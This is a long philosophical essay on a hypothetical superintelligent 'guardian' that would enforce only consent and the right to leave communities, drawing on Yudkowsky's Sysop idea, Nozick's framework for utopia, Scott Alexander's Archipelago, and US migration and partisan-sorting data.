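# Superintelligence That Enforces Only Consent and the Right to Leave

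## What a rule set of consent and exit would enforce

A few writers have proposed a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person or institution, that would only stop people and communities from interfering with one another without consent and keep everyone free to leave their community. Writers who imagine a beneficial superintelligence usually give it a broader goal, such as human flourishing or whatever people would want after long reflection. The idea of a superintelligence as a layer of rules underneath society goes back to the Sysop Scenario in AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), where one benevolent AI becomes the operating system for all the matter in the solar system.

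A superintelligence that enforces "no interference without consent" would stop a man from stabbing a stranger, but what it should do in other cases depends on what counts as interference and consent. It would have the power to clear a neighbour's smoke from a woman's bedroom, make a sect's members speak to a man who left, or stop a surgeon from operating on a patient who wants the surgery. Somebody would have to define both terms before it could tell which of these the rule requires.

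### Terms

From here on, a guardian is a superintelligence with overwhelming power that enforces a short, fixed set of rules and otherwise leaves people alone. A boundary is the line around a person or community that others may not cross without consent. Designs differ in what they draw boundaries around, and the kind of thing a design protects this way, such as a person, community or state, is its unit of protection. A crossing is any effect that passes a boundary, with or without consent. A violation is a crossing to which the protected party did not validly consent. A surgeon's cut and an attacker's cut are both crossings, but only the attacker's is a violation if the patient validly consented to the surgery. Consent ordinarily plays this role in ethics. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* says that competent adults who consent "can permit acts that would otherwise be rights violations."

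Valid consent is agreement by someone who is competent, informed, and neither coerced nor manipulated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, most philosophers hold that a person is coerced, roughly, when someone gets her agreement by threatening to leave her much worse off than she "is or should be". A robber threatens to make his victim worse off than she is, and a guardian could in principle observe that. If a boatman finds a drowning swimmer and demands a ruinous price to save her, he threatens only to row away, which would leave her no worse off than before he came. Whether he has coerced her depends on whether he owed her a rescue, and the guardian can't determine that by observation. To judge whether an act is interference, it needs a baseline that specifies what people are entitled to.

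Refusal works differently from agreement. The same entry describes a patient who refuses a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood a medical fact, when there is no time to correct him. His decision is uninformed, so it can hardly count as autonomous, but current practice still forbids doctors to restrain him and operate. If a guardian followed that practice, it would test a "yes" for competence and information but would usually accept a "no" without those tests.

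An exit right is an enforced entitlement to leave a community, whatever the community's own rules say. It conflicts somewhat with consent, because people can agree to stay. Someone might join an order and sign, soberly and with full information, a promise never to leave. If the guardian lets him out ten years later, it overrides an agreement between adults. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, explains that consent binds only if its content is acceptable, and most legal systems already refuse to enforce an agreement to become a slave. Simmons mentions two possible moral grounds, that nobody can give such rights away or that an agreement cannot create a moral duty to do something immoral. The designer of a guardian could use either ground, but neither follows from the bare idea that consent makes things permissible.

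Another question is whether anyone may leave the guardian itself. In the March 2001 mailing-list thread *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Jim Fehlinger asked Yudkowsky whether a person could split off a universe of their own and leave the Sysop for good. Yudkowsky allowed for departure after a catastrophe large enough to break the whole arrangement, and added that torture and child abuse might then return. An exit right, as the term is used here, is a right to leave communities, and the guardian's rules still apply to those who leave.

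### Why the design attracts people

The designers don't seem to need a theory of the good life. People have argued about that for a few thousand years without settling it, and a wrong answer built into a superintelligence might be impossible to reverse. A rule about consent appears to let people answer the question for themselves.

It also lets people who disagree live apart. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas argued for a similar arrangement among humans, without a superintelligence. He described a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions, with no hierarchy of authority. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) explains that the society is the sea and the associations are the islands. Members set their island's rules and may enforce them on one another, and anyone who won't comply leaves or is expelled. The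 islands need not be liberal internally. Norton observes that most liberals consider freedom of association and exit necessary. Kukathas is unusual in considering them sufficient as well. A guardian that enforced only consent and exit would come close to his position, but with a much more powerful enforcer.

The remaining attraction is the superintelligence's strength. A human government would have trouble enforcing even this short list of rules. Police arrive late, courts cost money, and an elder who has locked a gate can keep it locked for years before an outsider hears of it. If the state is too weak to keep the peace, strong communities take over weak ones, but if it is strong enough, people have reason to fear its officials. Yudkowsky raised a similar worry about Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which humanity lives peacefully as software in many independent "polises". He doubted that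 the peace would last if attack beats defence, since a single aggressor is enough to end it and one will turn up eventually. If defence beats attack, the result may be worse, because a ruling class could torture trillions of minds behind walls that nobody can break. A Sysop underneath all the polises removes both dangers, and it need not be intrusive. In Yudkowsky's example, which he himself called "incredibly anthropomorphic", a man can do anything he likes with the matter he controls until he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, and then he gets an "illegal operation" error.

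If the definition of a violation is slightly wrong, a guardian with near-perfect enforcement will enforce the mistake everywhere, a problem usually missing from these arguments. Human law works despite vague wording because police sometimes ignore violations, juries acquit and legislatures amend the law, but a guardian with a fixed list of rules has no such flexibility.

### Two senses of neutrality

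The claim that a guardian needs no theory of the good is a claim to neutrality. Political philosophers distinguish two kinds of neutrality, which Patten defines for states in *Liberal Neutrality*. A state violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgment about the value of a particular conception of the good. It violates neutrality of effects when a policy makes some conception of the good more or less successful, relative to an appropriate baseline, and the state does nothing to even things out for rival conceptions. Success can mean having more adherents or being easier to pursue.

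A guardian should not be expected to be neutral in its effects. Patten points out that "boring and unpopular ways of life" find it harder to flourish under basic liberties than under a legal system that locks people in. An exit right has the same effect. It will barely affect a monastery of contented volunteers, but a community that has always kept its doubters by guarding the road may be gone in two generations. Liberals generally don't think they owe such a community compensation, and defenders of neutrality mostly set aside neutrality of effects. In what follows, "neutral" means definable and justifiable without ranking ways of life or conceptions of the good, and does not imply equal effects.

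Neutrality of justification is an easier test to pass, and Patten thinks it is too easy. If legislators establish the majority's church because people will then obey the state more readily, the policy passes because they have not judged whether the religion is true or valuable, even though it plainly favours one religion. Patten therefore adds a further requirement, neutrality of treatment, which says that policies must accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally. A council that opens its field to any team meets this requirement even if the town has hundreds of softball players and too few cricketers for a game. A guardian with one set of general rules for everybody would seem to meet it too, but not one that drew a wider boundary around the largest religion to keep the peace.

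Thomas Nagel made a deeper objection, against John Rawls, who had tried to derive principles of justice from what people would choose without knowing their own place in society or their own idea of the good. Nagel replied, as Patten reports, that this supposedly neutral starting point already contained an individualistic ideal, in which the best anyone can wish for is to pursue their own path unimpeded as long as they respect the rights of others. A guardian would enforce very nearly that ideal. The objection doesn't trouble Patten, who bases neutrality on a value he admits is not neutral, a fair opportunity for self-determination. He accepts that ways of life hostile to other people's self-determination have no claim to neutral treatment. The designer of a guardian can do the same, but only by giving up the claim that the rules rest on no view about what matters.

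Perfectionists, who think the state may promote good ways of living, doubt that neutrality between those ways is a merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* includes Joseph Raz's argument that strict neutrality would endanger many cherished parts of a culture, since some valuable forms of life need political support to survive. A guardian that enforced only consent and exit would let them disappear, so long as everyone had consented to each step.

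### Two accounts of interference

Whether the definition is neutral, as opposed to the justification, depends on what "interference" means. On a factual account, interference is something that physically happens to you or physically stops you, whatever rights anybody has. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski uses "freedom" in this way in *Conceptual Claims Aren't Moral Claims* (2013), to mean the absence of interference by others. Writers who take a factual view can still narrow it. Isaiah Berlin, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, reserved "coercion" for deliberate interference by other human beings, so that a blind man who cannot read is not coerced. That is too narrow for a guardian, because a careless driver who breaks your leg has interfered with you without meaning to.

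The factual account has a problem once people own property. If a hungry man walks towards someone else's orchard, the guardian must either physically stop him or let him take the owner's apples. Zwolinski accepts that property rights interfere with freedom in some ways and protect it in others. A guardian ordered to prevent all interference could not do so, because either choice would leave someone blocked.

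The moralised account avoids this by building rights into the definition of liberty. On the version Bader sets out in *Liberty and justice*, a person is unfree to do something only if she has a right to do it and someone prevents her in a way that violates her rights. Someone locked in a room without justification is unfree to go for a walk, but someone whose usual path is blocked by a building she has no claim against is merely unable to go that way. If she had no right to do something, stopping her takes away no liberty. So the man at the orchard loses no liberty, just as a man loses none when someone stops him from going on a killing spree.

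Defining liberty by rights gives the guardian a verdict in every case, but somebody has to supply the list of rights, and liberty can no longer help to choose it. Robert Nozick argued that keeping wealth in any fixed pattern, such as equality, takes constant interference with liberty. Bader shows that this argument works only if people already have the property rights Nozick wanted to defend. An egalitarian can start from a different list, on which nobody has a right to make a transfer that upsets equality, so preventing the transfer infringes no one's liberty. A guardian that enforced equal shares and one that enforced inherited titles could therefore both truthfully report no violations. In *Against Moralized Freedom*, Zwolinski makes this point to his fellow libertarians. They often say that ownership is attractive because you need no planner's permission to paint your bedroom wall, but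 they can't use that argument if they define liberty by rights.

Neither account therefore gives a designer usable boundaries without values. Under the factual account, which ranks nothing, far too many acts count as boundary crossings. The moralised account yields a sensible number because someone has already decided who is entitled to what. A designer could start from physical crossings and add a rule for which of them count, but the rule would have to be defensible without ranking ways of life, and it is not obvious that such a rule exists.

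### The four questions

Any design of this kind, and any real community that lives by similar rules, has to answer four questions.

The rules could protect communities, individuals, or both. A guardian that protects only communities would leave each one's internal affairs to its members, while one that protects individuals would have authority inside every household. A design that protects both must specify which takes priority when a community's rules conflict with a member's wishes. The question of whom to protect also arises for beings who did not exist when the rules began. Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to step in if someone built an AI on a home computer in order to torment it, so that AI would be protected from the moment it existed. Children are the more familiar case, since they are born into communities they never agreed to join.

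An effect on someone may be a blow, a smell, a radio signal, a rumour or the loss of a customer to a rival shop. Nobody proposes to forbid all of these, and the baseline determines which ones are forbidden.

The hard cases of consent often involve no threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some writers hold that his consent is involuntary because he has no decent alternative. But a rich patient whose only hope is a drug with miserable side effects has no decent alternative either, and nobody thinks her doctor wrongs her by supplying it. One proposal is that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly curtails a person's options, but judging what is unfair again requires a baseline. A guardian would face the same problem with anyone who joined a harsh community because all the others within reach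 were harsher.

A rule set of consent and exit must settle what people may take when they leave. Leaving has an exit cost, meaning whatever a person loses by going: property, family, standing, or skills that are worth nothing elsewhere. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat read Kukathas as holding that freedom of exit is only a right not to be coerced when one wants to leave. They think this is insufficient and want people to have the real capabilities to go. Providing those capabilities takes resources, so what a person may take depends on endowments, the resources that each person or community holds when the rules begin to apply or when a new person comes into existence. A member who owns nothing in her own name could starve after leaving, even if nobody stops her from going. A share of the common property would keep her alive, but it would come out of what the others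 hold, and they may never have consented to give it.

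## Nozick's framework for utopia

Robert Nozick makes the most ambitious philosophical case for an order based on consent and exit in Part III of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In the first two parts, he argues that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. Nozick worried that such a state would look "pale and feeble" next to the dreams of utopian writers. He therefore asked what a utopia would have to be like, and concluded that the minimal state is a framework for many utopias. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia at Fifty*, Skoble (2024) still considers the book's pluralism about human nature its less examined side.

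Nozick kept this argument separate from his theory of rights. If the argument works, people could accept the framework whatever they think about rights, which is close to what the designer of a neutral guardian wants.

### The possible-worlds model

Nozick takes utopia to be the best imaginable world for each person who lives in it. He asks you to imagine a world to live in, which then comes into existence. You also imagine its inhabitants, who may be people who never existed. Every rational inhabitant can then stay or create a new world in the same way and move there. Your world continues without those who leave, and you may leave it too. The inhabitants of the new worlds have the same choice, so people keep leaving and creating worlds until, perhaps, everyone in some world chooses to stay. Nozick calls such a world stable. Nobody in it can imagine another world that they would rather live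 in and that they believe would last.

You can't make yourself absolute monarch of a stable world, because your subjects would all move to an otherwise identical world without you. More generally, no group inside a stable world could do better by leaving together. Game theorists use the term "core" for the set of ways of dividing a group's gains that meet this condition.

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal farm together and harvest 12 sacks of grain, which all three value equally. Ann and Ben would harvest 9 without Cal, Ann and Cal 7 without Ben, Ben and Cal 6 without Ann, and anyone alone 2. Cal therefore adds 3 sacks. If he takes 5, Ann and Ben have 7 between them, and they will leave for a world without him where they have 9. If he takes 3, they gain nothing by leaving. By the same subtraction, Ben can take at most 5 and Ann at most 6. If Ann gets 5, Ben 4 and Cal 3, nobody would gain by leaving,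 either alone or in a pair.

Nozick makes the stronger claim that everyone in a stable world receives exactly what they add. He pictures associations bidding for members as firms bid for workers. If one offers Cal 2 sacks, another that values him equally can offer 2.5, and so on up to 3. I think the argument that no one gets more than they add is stronger than this argument that no one gets less. The three contributions on the farm add up to 14 sacks and the harvest is only 12, so the members can't all receive what they add. Ann, who has 5, can imagine an identical farm that gives her 5.5, but Ben or Cal on that farm can imagine another that suits him better. Nozick admits that he has not guaranteed that any stable group exists. In his own example, a community's total benefit grows with the square of its membership, so everyone keeps leaving for a larger community.

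The limit applies only to what the others give up. Cal may enjoy their company enormously, since they give up nothing by it. They may also give him gifts, or everyone in a world may accept another rule, such as equal shares. But anyone who disagrees can leave for a world with a different rule, so a person whose care takes more than he contributes depends on other people's generosity. The others don't have to expel him, because they can move to a world without him. Nozick notes that deciding whether to do this is the same as deciding whether to admit him in the first place.

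The model also needs a rule about creating people, because otherwise you could imagine people who want nothing more than to be slaves in your world. Nozick forbids you to describe inhabitants in a way that logically implies this preference or that, as far as you know, would cause them to have it. He allows consequences you don't know about, because you can't exploit them.

### Where the real world departs from the model

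The model's real-world counterpart is a range of communities that people may enter if admitted and leave if they wish, with some central authority above them. Nozick lists four differences between the model and the real world, and later adds the problem of children.

We can't create the people we would like to live with. Nozick gives the authority no role in solving this problem, so people have to settle for the community closest to what they want. A guardian able to make new minds could partly solve it. Someone who wanted a medieval village and found thirty volunteers could ask for three hundred more villagers. The ban on made-to-order preferences would then have to become an actual law, and Nozick's exemption for unknown consequences would cover almost nothing if a superintelligence could predict how each villager would turn out. The guardian still couldn't supply a particular existing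 person, such as someone's former wife, without her agreement.

Real communities also affect one another, whereas in the model they can only draw away each other's members. The authority's main job is to stop communities from seizing one another's people or assets and to settle disputes that they can't settle peacefully. Bader's *The framework for utopia* points out that the argument contains no account of property, so it leaves open what counts as an asset. A guardian that could stop every raid would still have to get its baseline of who owns what from somewhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that the earlier parts of the book have a theory of property and of boundary crossings that are permissible with compensation. But Part III was supposed to stand without those parts.

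Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes time and money, and Nozick gives the authority no role in either. Bader thinks this omission matters because a community may keep its members only because they can't afford to leave, in which case its stability isn't evidence that it suits them. He suggests that this could justify a more-than-minimal state that made moving cheaper. A guardian could do more about this departure from Nozick's model than about any other, since it could describe every community accurately and carry anyone anywhere, though it couldn't give people back the friends and standing they had left behind.

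Some communities will try to keep their members from leaving, or from learning that there is anywhere else to go. Nozick has the authority enforce the right to leave, and a guardian could free anyone who was physically confined. Ignorance is harder to deal with, because a community that bans outside news will regard the guardian's broadcasts as a crossing of its boundary, and Nozick himself rejects compulsory information programmes for people who join new communities. He also sees that a leaver may owe something. The community may have paid for his training on the agreement that he would use it there, or he may be abandoning a family or trying to escape punishment for an offence. "What may he take out with him?" Nozick asks. He says that the principles will be complicated but doesn't give them, and making the enforcer more powerful wouldn't supply them.

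Nozick says that children "present yet more difficult problems". Someone must make sure they know the range of alternatives, but their community may think it important that they not hear about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. A guardian could tell every child about the alternatives, but it would need a rule about what to tell them, at what age and over whose objections, and I don't see how to write one without a view about upbringing. Scott Alexander's later Archipelago has the same problem.

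Nozick refers readers to the usual literature on federations and checks and balances for ways to control the authority itself. He would make the framework's voluntary character permanent but leave room to improve the details.

### Illiberal communities in a liberal framework

The framework is libertarian, but the communities inside it, like the islands of Kukathas's archipelago, need not be. They may restrict books, regulate sex or redistribute income, all of which Nozick would condemn if a state did them. He thinks people may agree to restrictions that no government may impose. A small communist community may refuse to let a member opt out of sharing, even if an exemption would be easy to arrange. It may refuse even if nearly everybody prefers communism and he has no other kind of community to join. In Nozick's view, this doesn't violate the dissenter's rights, because he has no right to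 other people's cooperation in living differently.

Nozick gives two reasons why a nation may not impose illiberal rules as a community may. Unlike citizens of a nation, members of a face-to-face community can't avoid seeing conduct that offends them, and they can own their land jointly and set rules for it. Ownership seems to me the more important reason, because offence alone would justify too much. Nozick asks whether a village majority that may ban nudity in the street may also ban anyone not wearing a badge to show that he has given to the needy, and he leaves the question unanswered. If joint ownership is what entitles a community to be illiberal, people's freedom depends a good deal on the endowments, and a guardian has to know who rightly owns the land before it can say which rules are legitimate.

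Nozick concedes that "if you don't like it, leave" is a weaker answer than "don't join" when a community changes around someone who has spent his life there. He suggests that new members could demand a contract that compensates them if the community departs from an agreed structure, and use the money to move. This helps adults who join knowingly, but not people born in the community, who never negotiated a contract.

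A contract can also take away a person's right to leave. Nozick believes that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, but Bader shows that Nozick's two lines of argument conflict here. On the theory of rights, a community may hold a man to his promise to stay, and doing so isn't coercion. On the utopia argument in Part III, a man who no longer wants to be in a community isn't in his utopia, whatever he signed, so he must be free to go. A guardian can't follow both arguments, and if its designer chooses an exit right that nobody can sign away, that choice fits the utopia argument but conflicts with Nozick's theory of rights.

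### Does the framework favour any utopia?

Nozick says the framework is compatible with almost every particular utopia but guarantees none. The exceptions are utopias of force and dominance. Fowler (1980), in *Stability and Utopia*, applied to Nozick's argument a gibe once aimed at Darwin, that the good parts aren't new and the new parts aren't good. He also complained, in a line Bader quotes, that from the communities' point of view the minimal state "is forcing its ideals on them".

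Bader defends the neutrality of Nozick's framework, within limits. Even imperialists, Nozick's name for utopians who would force everybody into one pattern, can found a community and live by their principles, as long as they don't force them on other communities. So the framework can in principle satisfy everyone's preferences about their own community, but not always their preferences about how other people live or which framework should govern everyone. Bader accepts that any framework is imposed on those who would prefer another. He defends this one because preferences about one's own community are the largest non-arbitrary set that could be satisfied for everybody at once.

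This defence assumes that a utopia has to be best for each inhabitant by that inhabitant's own standards, though not that coercion is wrong. A person who thinks a good society is one that obeys God's law has no reason to grant that assumption. Bader replies that people who judge by an outside standard are debating what is good, and could do without the word "utopia". He may be right about the word, but the believer still has no reason to accept a guardian built on the defence's definition of utopia.

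Nozick has a separate argument for people who think one kind of community is best for everyone. He argues that nobody knows enough to design it, so they should let many communities compete, with people leaving those that don't work. He calls this a filter device. Bader objects that a state that paid people to experiment might filter better. The argument also may not apply to a superintelligent guardian. Nozick's point was that no person or group could draw up an adequate plan for beings as complex as themselves, but a superintelligence might be far more complex than the people it planned for. Its designers would have to argue that people differ too much for one kind of community to suit everyone, rather than that planners know too little.

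Bader's most serious finding is that the argument's only test is whether the people who exist now would rather live elsewhere. A ruler could pass it by killing everyone who is dissatisfied, or by brainwashing them until they are content. A guardian whose only aim is stable communities could do the same. To rule this out, its designer has to add a right not to be killed and some limit on changing people's minds, even though the argument was supposed to work without a theory of rights. Bader concludes that Part III is best read as extra support for the minimal state, not as an independent argument for it.

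### Ideals that need everyone

Some people want a kind of unity that no single community can provide. Nozick describes an ideal in which all human beings love and help one another in everything they do, or work together at one great task. He compares it to a basketball team whose players care only about playing well and gladly score fewer points for the sake of the team. Under the framework, any group may live like this, but nothing ensures that the rest of humanity will join. Nozick answers that enthusiasts may recruit whomever they can, but "none have the right to impose their vision of unity upon the rest".

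The framework therefore suits some kinds of utopians better than others. Nozick's "existential" utopians want their kind of community to exist somewhere, and they lose nothing by accepting the framework. Missionary utopians want everyone to join freely, so they can support it too, though they will probably be disappointed. Imperialists will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them.

Persuasion is also less useful to the missionaries than it sounds, for a reason Nozick himself gives. He imagines all the landowners in a country agreeing that nobody may live on their land without giving part of his income to the poor. He says such an agreement couldn't last, because somebody would be tempted to defect, and unanimity "is only as strong as its weakest link". An ideal that needs everyone has the same weakness, because one person can defeat it by declining and each new generation has to be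 won over again. A monastic ideal avoids this problem because it needs only enough volunteers to fill a monastery.

A guardian would improve the prospects of some of these ideals. Some pacifists think no community can safely disarm until every community does. They need universal participation only because they fear attack, so a guardian that prevented attacks would remove that need. It could not help people who want universal brotherhood in this way, because they want universal participation for its own sake.

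People who want nobody anywhere to kill animals are a harder case. Bader's account treats their wish as a preference about how others live, which the framework may leave unsatisfied. They would answer that a butcher crosses the cow's boundary. Nozick gives the power to leave to every "rational" creature, meaning any being with the properties that give humans their full rights, but he declines to say there what those properties are. A guardian's designer would have to specify them, or the guardian couldn't tell whether these people are interfering with the butcher or reporting a violation.

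## Scott Alexander's Archipelago

The blogger Scott Alexander described an order much like Nozick's in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), but gave more detail about what the central authority would do. He began with a problem in liberalism, which usually lets people do as they like unless they harm someone else. What Alexander calls the Strict Principle of Harm counts only violence and theft as harm. It therefore allows tobacco billboards, but if more people smoke because of them, "it was their own choice" seems a poor answer. The Loose Principle of Harm also lets a government act against indirect harms like this one. But opponents of gay marriage and of religious schools can then both claim to be preventing indirect harm, and people go back to fighting over whose way of life to ban.

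Alexander's solution is to let people who disagree about indirect harm live in different places. In his thought experiment, a wizard reveals an uncharted archipelago and offers a free galleon to anyone who can gather enough like-minded friends for a self-sustaining colony. Some conservatives start a community that shows only wholesome films, and people who want to lose weight start one that bans leaving open boxes of donuts in the doctors' lounge. A community usually has a charter that states its ideals and system of government, which can be anything from direct democracy to absolute monarchy.

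The wizard doesn't want to rule, so he sets up a united government, UniGov, which does a guardian's job with an army instead of a superintelligence. In an earlier version of the essay, posted on a text-comparison site, Alexander traced the idea to an online role-playing game he had run. The game's world government was closer to a guardian than UniGov is, because it used "transhuman powers" to hold each homeland at the level of technology its people had chosen and to keep everyone else out.

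### How UniGov acquires its duties

UniGov's first duty is to prevent war. Every community contributes to a military whose only job is to stop any community that invades another. This rule is easy to apply on empty islands, where the first settlers take nobody's land. Once two communities claim the same harbour, UniGov needs a baseline to tell the invader from the defender. It also has to decide that peace matters more than a pacifist community's objection to paying for an army.

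UniGov also handles externalities, the costs that one community's activities impose on others. If some communities emit so much carbon that the warming threatens to destroy others, UniGov orders them to stop and sends the military if they refuse. It must decide how much warming is too much, and whether to shut down one island's only industry to save another island's coast. Carbon does its damage through a long chain of causes, so UniGov is already applying something like the Loose Principle of Harm between communities. It therefore faces the same arguments over indirect harm that the islands were supposed to end.

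UniGov's third duty is to prevent what Alexander calls memetic contamination. Each community decides how much outside information it wants, and nobody may broadcast more into it or bring televisions to people who have chosen to live without them. This is the most neutral of UniGov's duties in that it enforces the community's decision without having to judge whether a film is harmful. But UniGov still has to decide who speaks for the community. If a monarch bans foreign news that half his subjects want to read, the rule as Alexander states it protects the monarch's choice over theirs.

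Alexander then extends UniGov's protection from communities to individuals. He imagines conservative Christians who found a community and have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. She can go to a UniGov embassy at any time and ask for a free ticket out, and UniGov will fly her to a community she prefers. If anyone uses "the slightest amount of coercion" to keep her, UniGov burns the city down.

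UniGov therefore has to define coercion. Parents who lock the door are clearly coercing their daughter. If they say they will never speak to her again, or will leave the farm to her brother, whether this is coercion depends, as with the boatman and the swimmer, on what they owed her. Alexander also doesn't say whether someone accused of a crime may leave. Letting everyone leave would allow murderers to flee, but letting communities hold anyone accused of a crime would allow them to criminalize the daughter's relationship and hold her for it. UniGov would need its own list of offences that justify holding a person, so it would have to decide which parts of each community's moral code to respect. The free ticket also leaves open Nozick's question about what a leaver may take with her.

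A child may be too young to know that she can leave, or her parents may have taught her that leaving is a betrayal. Alexander therefore has UniGov enforce "pretty strict laws on child-rearing" and send a representative to teach every child a class about the other communities and the nearest place to ask for a way out. The class includes a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world". UniGov has to choose that view, and teaching it to the children of creationists, or of parents who think obedience is the highest virtue, would almost certainly contradict something the parents care about. Alexander concedes that there is no perfect solution. The class is also an exception to the third duty, because UniGov is sending information into communities that have asked not to receive it.

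UniGov runs the capital as an "inoffensive, neutral option" that admits anyone, and the capital always comes first on the list of communities that children learn about. UniGov still has to choose the city's laws on marriage, alcohol, abortion and what schools teach. These choices matter most to people whom no other community will admit. For them, living in Archipelago amounts to living in one ordinary state, and Alexander doesn't say whether they can vote in it.

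The last duty concerns people who take a community's benefits and then move away. Parents might move somewhere with high taxes and excellent schools, then leave as soon as their children have finished. Communities can refuse to admit some of these families. UniGov deals with the rest by charging them higher taxes in their new homes to subsidise the old community. Alexander notices that the daughter might then have to pay the community that oppressed her, so he suggests that the money could go to UniGov instead, as a deterrent. She would still have to pay, so UniGov would be making it more expensive to leave when it exists to protect the right to do so. To charge only "malicious" movers, it has to separate people who took advantage from people who fled, and decide what someone owes for an upbringing she didn't ask for.

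A rule against attacks grew into an education and tax policy because each duty left a gap or created a new problem. A ban on invasions doesn't limit carbon emissions, and neither measure stops unwanted broadcasts. Once a community can block broadcasts, its members may not know they could live anywhere else, so a right to leave does them little good without a class about the alternatives. People who leave also need somewhere that has to accept them, which is the purpose of the capital. When leaving is free and a destination is guaranteed, people can collect benefits and go, which is the reason for the tax.

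Alexander says that UniGov "does very very little" apart from the parts about children and taxes, and he compares it to a libertarian's minimal state. But those two parts cover much of what people fight about in ordinary politics, and in a later passage on racial separatism he adds redistribution from richer communities to poorer ones. A designer could end the list earlier, but if it ended at "no attacks", some people would spend their lives in communities they would have left if they had known they could.

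### Exit and voice

People whom an organisation treats badly can leave it, which the economist Albert O. Hirschman called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. A dissatisfied citizen uses exit by emigrating and voice by voting or protesting. Archipelago guarantees exit to everyone and leaves voice to each community's charter.

Alexander thinks the freedom to leave a community can achieve much of what a say in running it would. Suppose a factory's owners mistreat their workers, and UniGov will fly any worker to a community with a communally owned factory. He argues that the owners will soon run short of labour and have to let the remaining workers unionise. He sees this as a reason for people on the left to like Archipelago. Even where oppression persists, people can at least get away from it, as Jews did by moving from Eastern Europe to America.

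The argument works when oppressors need the people they oppress. A majority that despises a minority may be glad to see it go, so easy exit gives the majority what it wanted. As in Nozick's model, a threat to leave gives people bargaining power only to the extent that others would lose by their departure. Departures can also weaken voice, since the people who leave are often the ones who would have voted against the rulers.

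Abortion bans in the United States offer a partial test, because the Supreme Court's 2022 *Dobbs* decision let states adopt very different rules within a short time. In *Are People Fleeing States with Abortion Bans?*, Dench, Lifchez and colleagues (2025) compared states using postal change-of-address data and found that bans increased net outflows, more for single-person households than for families. The economics site EconoFact puts the loss at about 128,700 residents across 13 states in the year after the decision. At the pace of spring 2023, those states would lose just under 1 percent of their population over five years.

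So people do respond to rules, some more than others. *The Costs of Conservatism* (Downey and Liu, 2023) estimates that having a Republican governor reduces the inflow of college-educated workers to a state by about 13 percent a year over the four years after an election. Employers and tax offices want these workers, which gives the workers some leverage even if they never complain. But Alexander's claim also requires the rulers to give way, and he himself wrote that competition for residents didn't seem to have made American states converge on their policies.

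### Do people move for political reasons?

Alexander doubted that many people would use the right to leave. "What if we held an exit rights party, and nobody came?" he asked. Americans can move to another state by driving there and renting a room, and states differ a good deal on taxes, crime, education and guns. Yet he saw little politically motivated movement apart from the small Free State Project, a campaign to get libertarians to move to New Hampshire. Few people carried out their threats to move to Canada, either. He thought property, friends, family and jobs keep people where they are. The people who can leave a country easily are very poor refugees with nothing to lose and very rich people who already keep their money elsewhere.

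Americans still don't often move between states. According to USAFacts' *What states are people moving to and from?*, 7.16 million people did so in 2024, or 2.1 percent of the population aged one or older. They move mostly for domestic reasons. In United Van Lines' *2025 National Movers Study*, a survey of the moving company's customers, 29 percent were moving mainly to be closer to family, 26 percent for a job and 14 percent to retire. Among people who moved any distance in 2022, 41.6 percent did so mainly for housing and 26.5 percent for family, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Change in Marital Status Became More Common Reason for Moving* (2023). The Census survey sorts its 20 specific reasons into housing, family, employment and "other", so anyone who moved for politics would probably be counted under "other".

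More people move from Democratic to Republican states than the reverse, though. Carbonaro (2026), in *Map reveals where Americans are leaving blue for red states*, reports figures from a marketplace for moving companies, which counted about 1.56 million interstate moves from January to August 2026. Of these, 252,166 went from Democratic-leaning to Republican-leaning states and about 165,500 went the other way, a difference of 86,626, or about one move in eighteen. Carbonaro points out that the data don't show why people moved, and California and New York, which had the biggest losses, are also expensive places to live.

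Some people move for political reasons. GBH's *The red state, blue state divide is real* (2026) describes Jessa Davis, a trans woman who left Texas for Seattle after threats, and Kirby Wilbur, a conservative talk-show host who left the Seattle area for a Texas suburb. Both use the word "refugee". Estate agents now serve both groups. Conservative Move says it has helped thousands of people, and the founder of Flee Red States counts 40 completed sales. But the political scientist Steven Webster told the reporter that affordable homes and good schools far outweigh any wish to live among fellow partisans.

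The best evidence on how much moving contributes to political sorting comes from *Sources and Extent of Rising Partisan Segregation in the U.S.* (Brown, Cantoni and colleagues, 2025), which used voter files to follow more than 143 million registered voters from 2008 to 2020 in the states that record party membership. Democrats and Republicans became more separated at every geographic level, from congressional districts down to single blocks. Moving explained only 12.0 percent of the change in the share of Democrats in counties that were becoming more Democratic, and 14.1 percent in counties that were becoming more Republican. In the first group, the largest cause was young voters replacing those who died (46.9 percent); in the second, it was people switching parties. The figures for moving include people who moved for jobs or housing and happened to share the new place's politics, so deliberate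 political moves presumably account for less.

Martin and Webster, in *Does residential sorting explain geographic polarization?*, had already found that partisan bias in where people move was too small to maintain the existing separation, so if nobody changed party, ordinary moving would gradually mix the two sides. Other researchers see more sorting. Gimpel, Newton and Reeves compared movers with non-movers in 215 metropolitan areas across nine states, and found "surprisingly high levels of sorting" even among people who moved within the same area. *Rooted America* (2022) shows more migration between politically similar counties than between dissimilar ones. These findings are compatible, since people may often move to places like the ones they left while party switching and new voters may still do much more to change the map.

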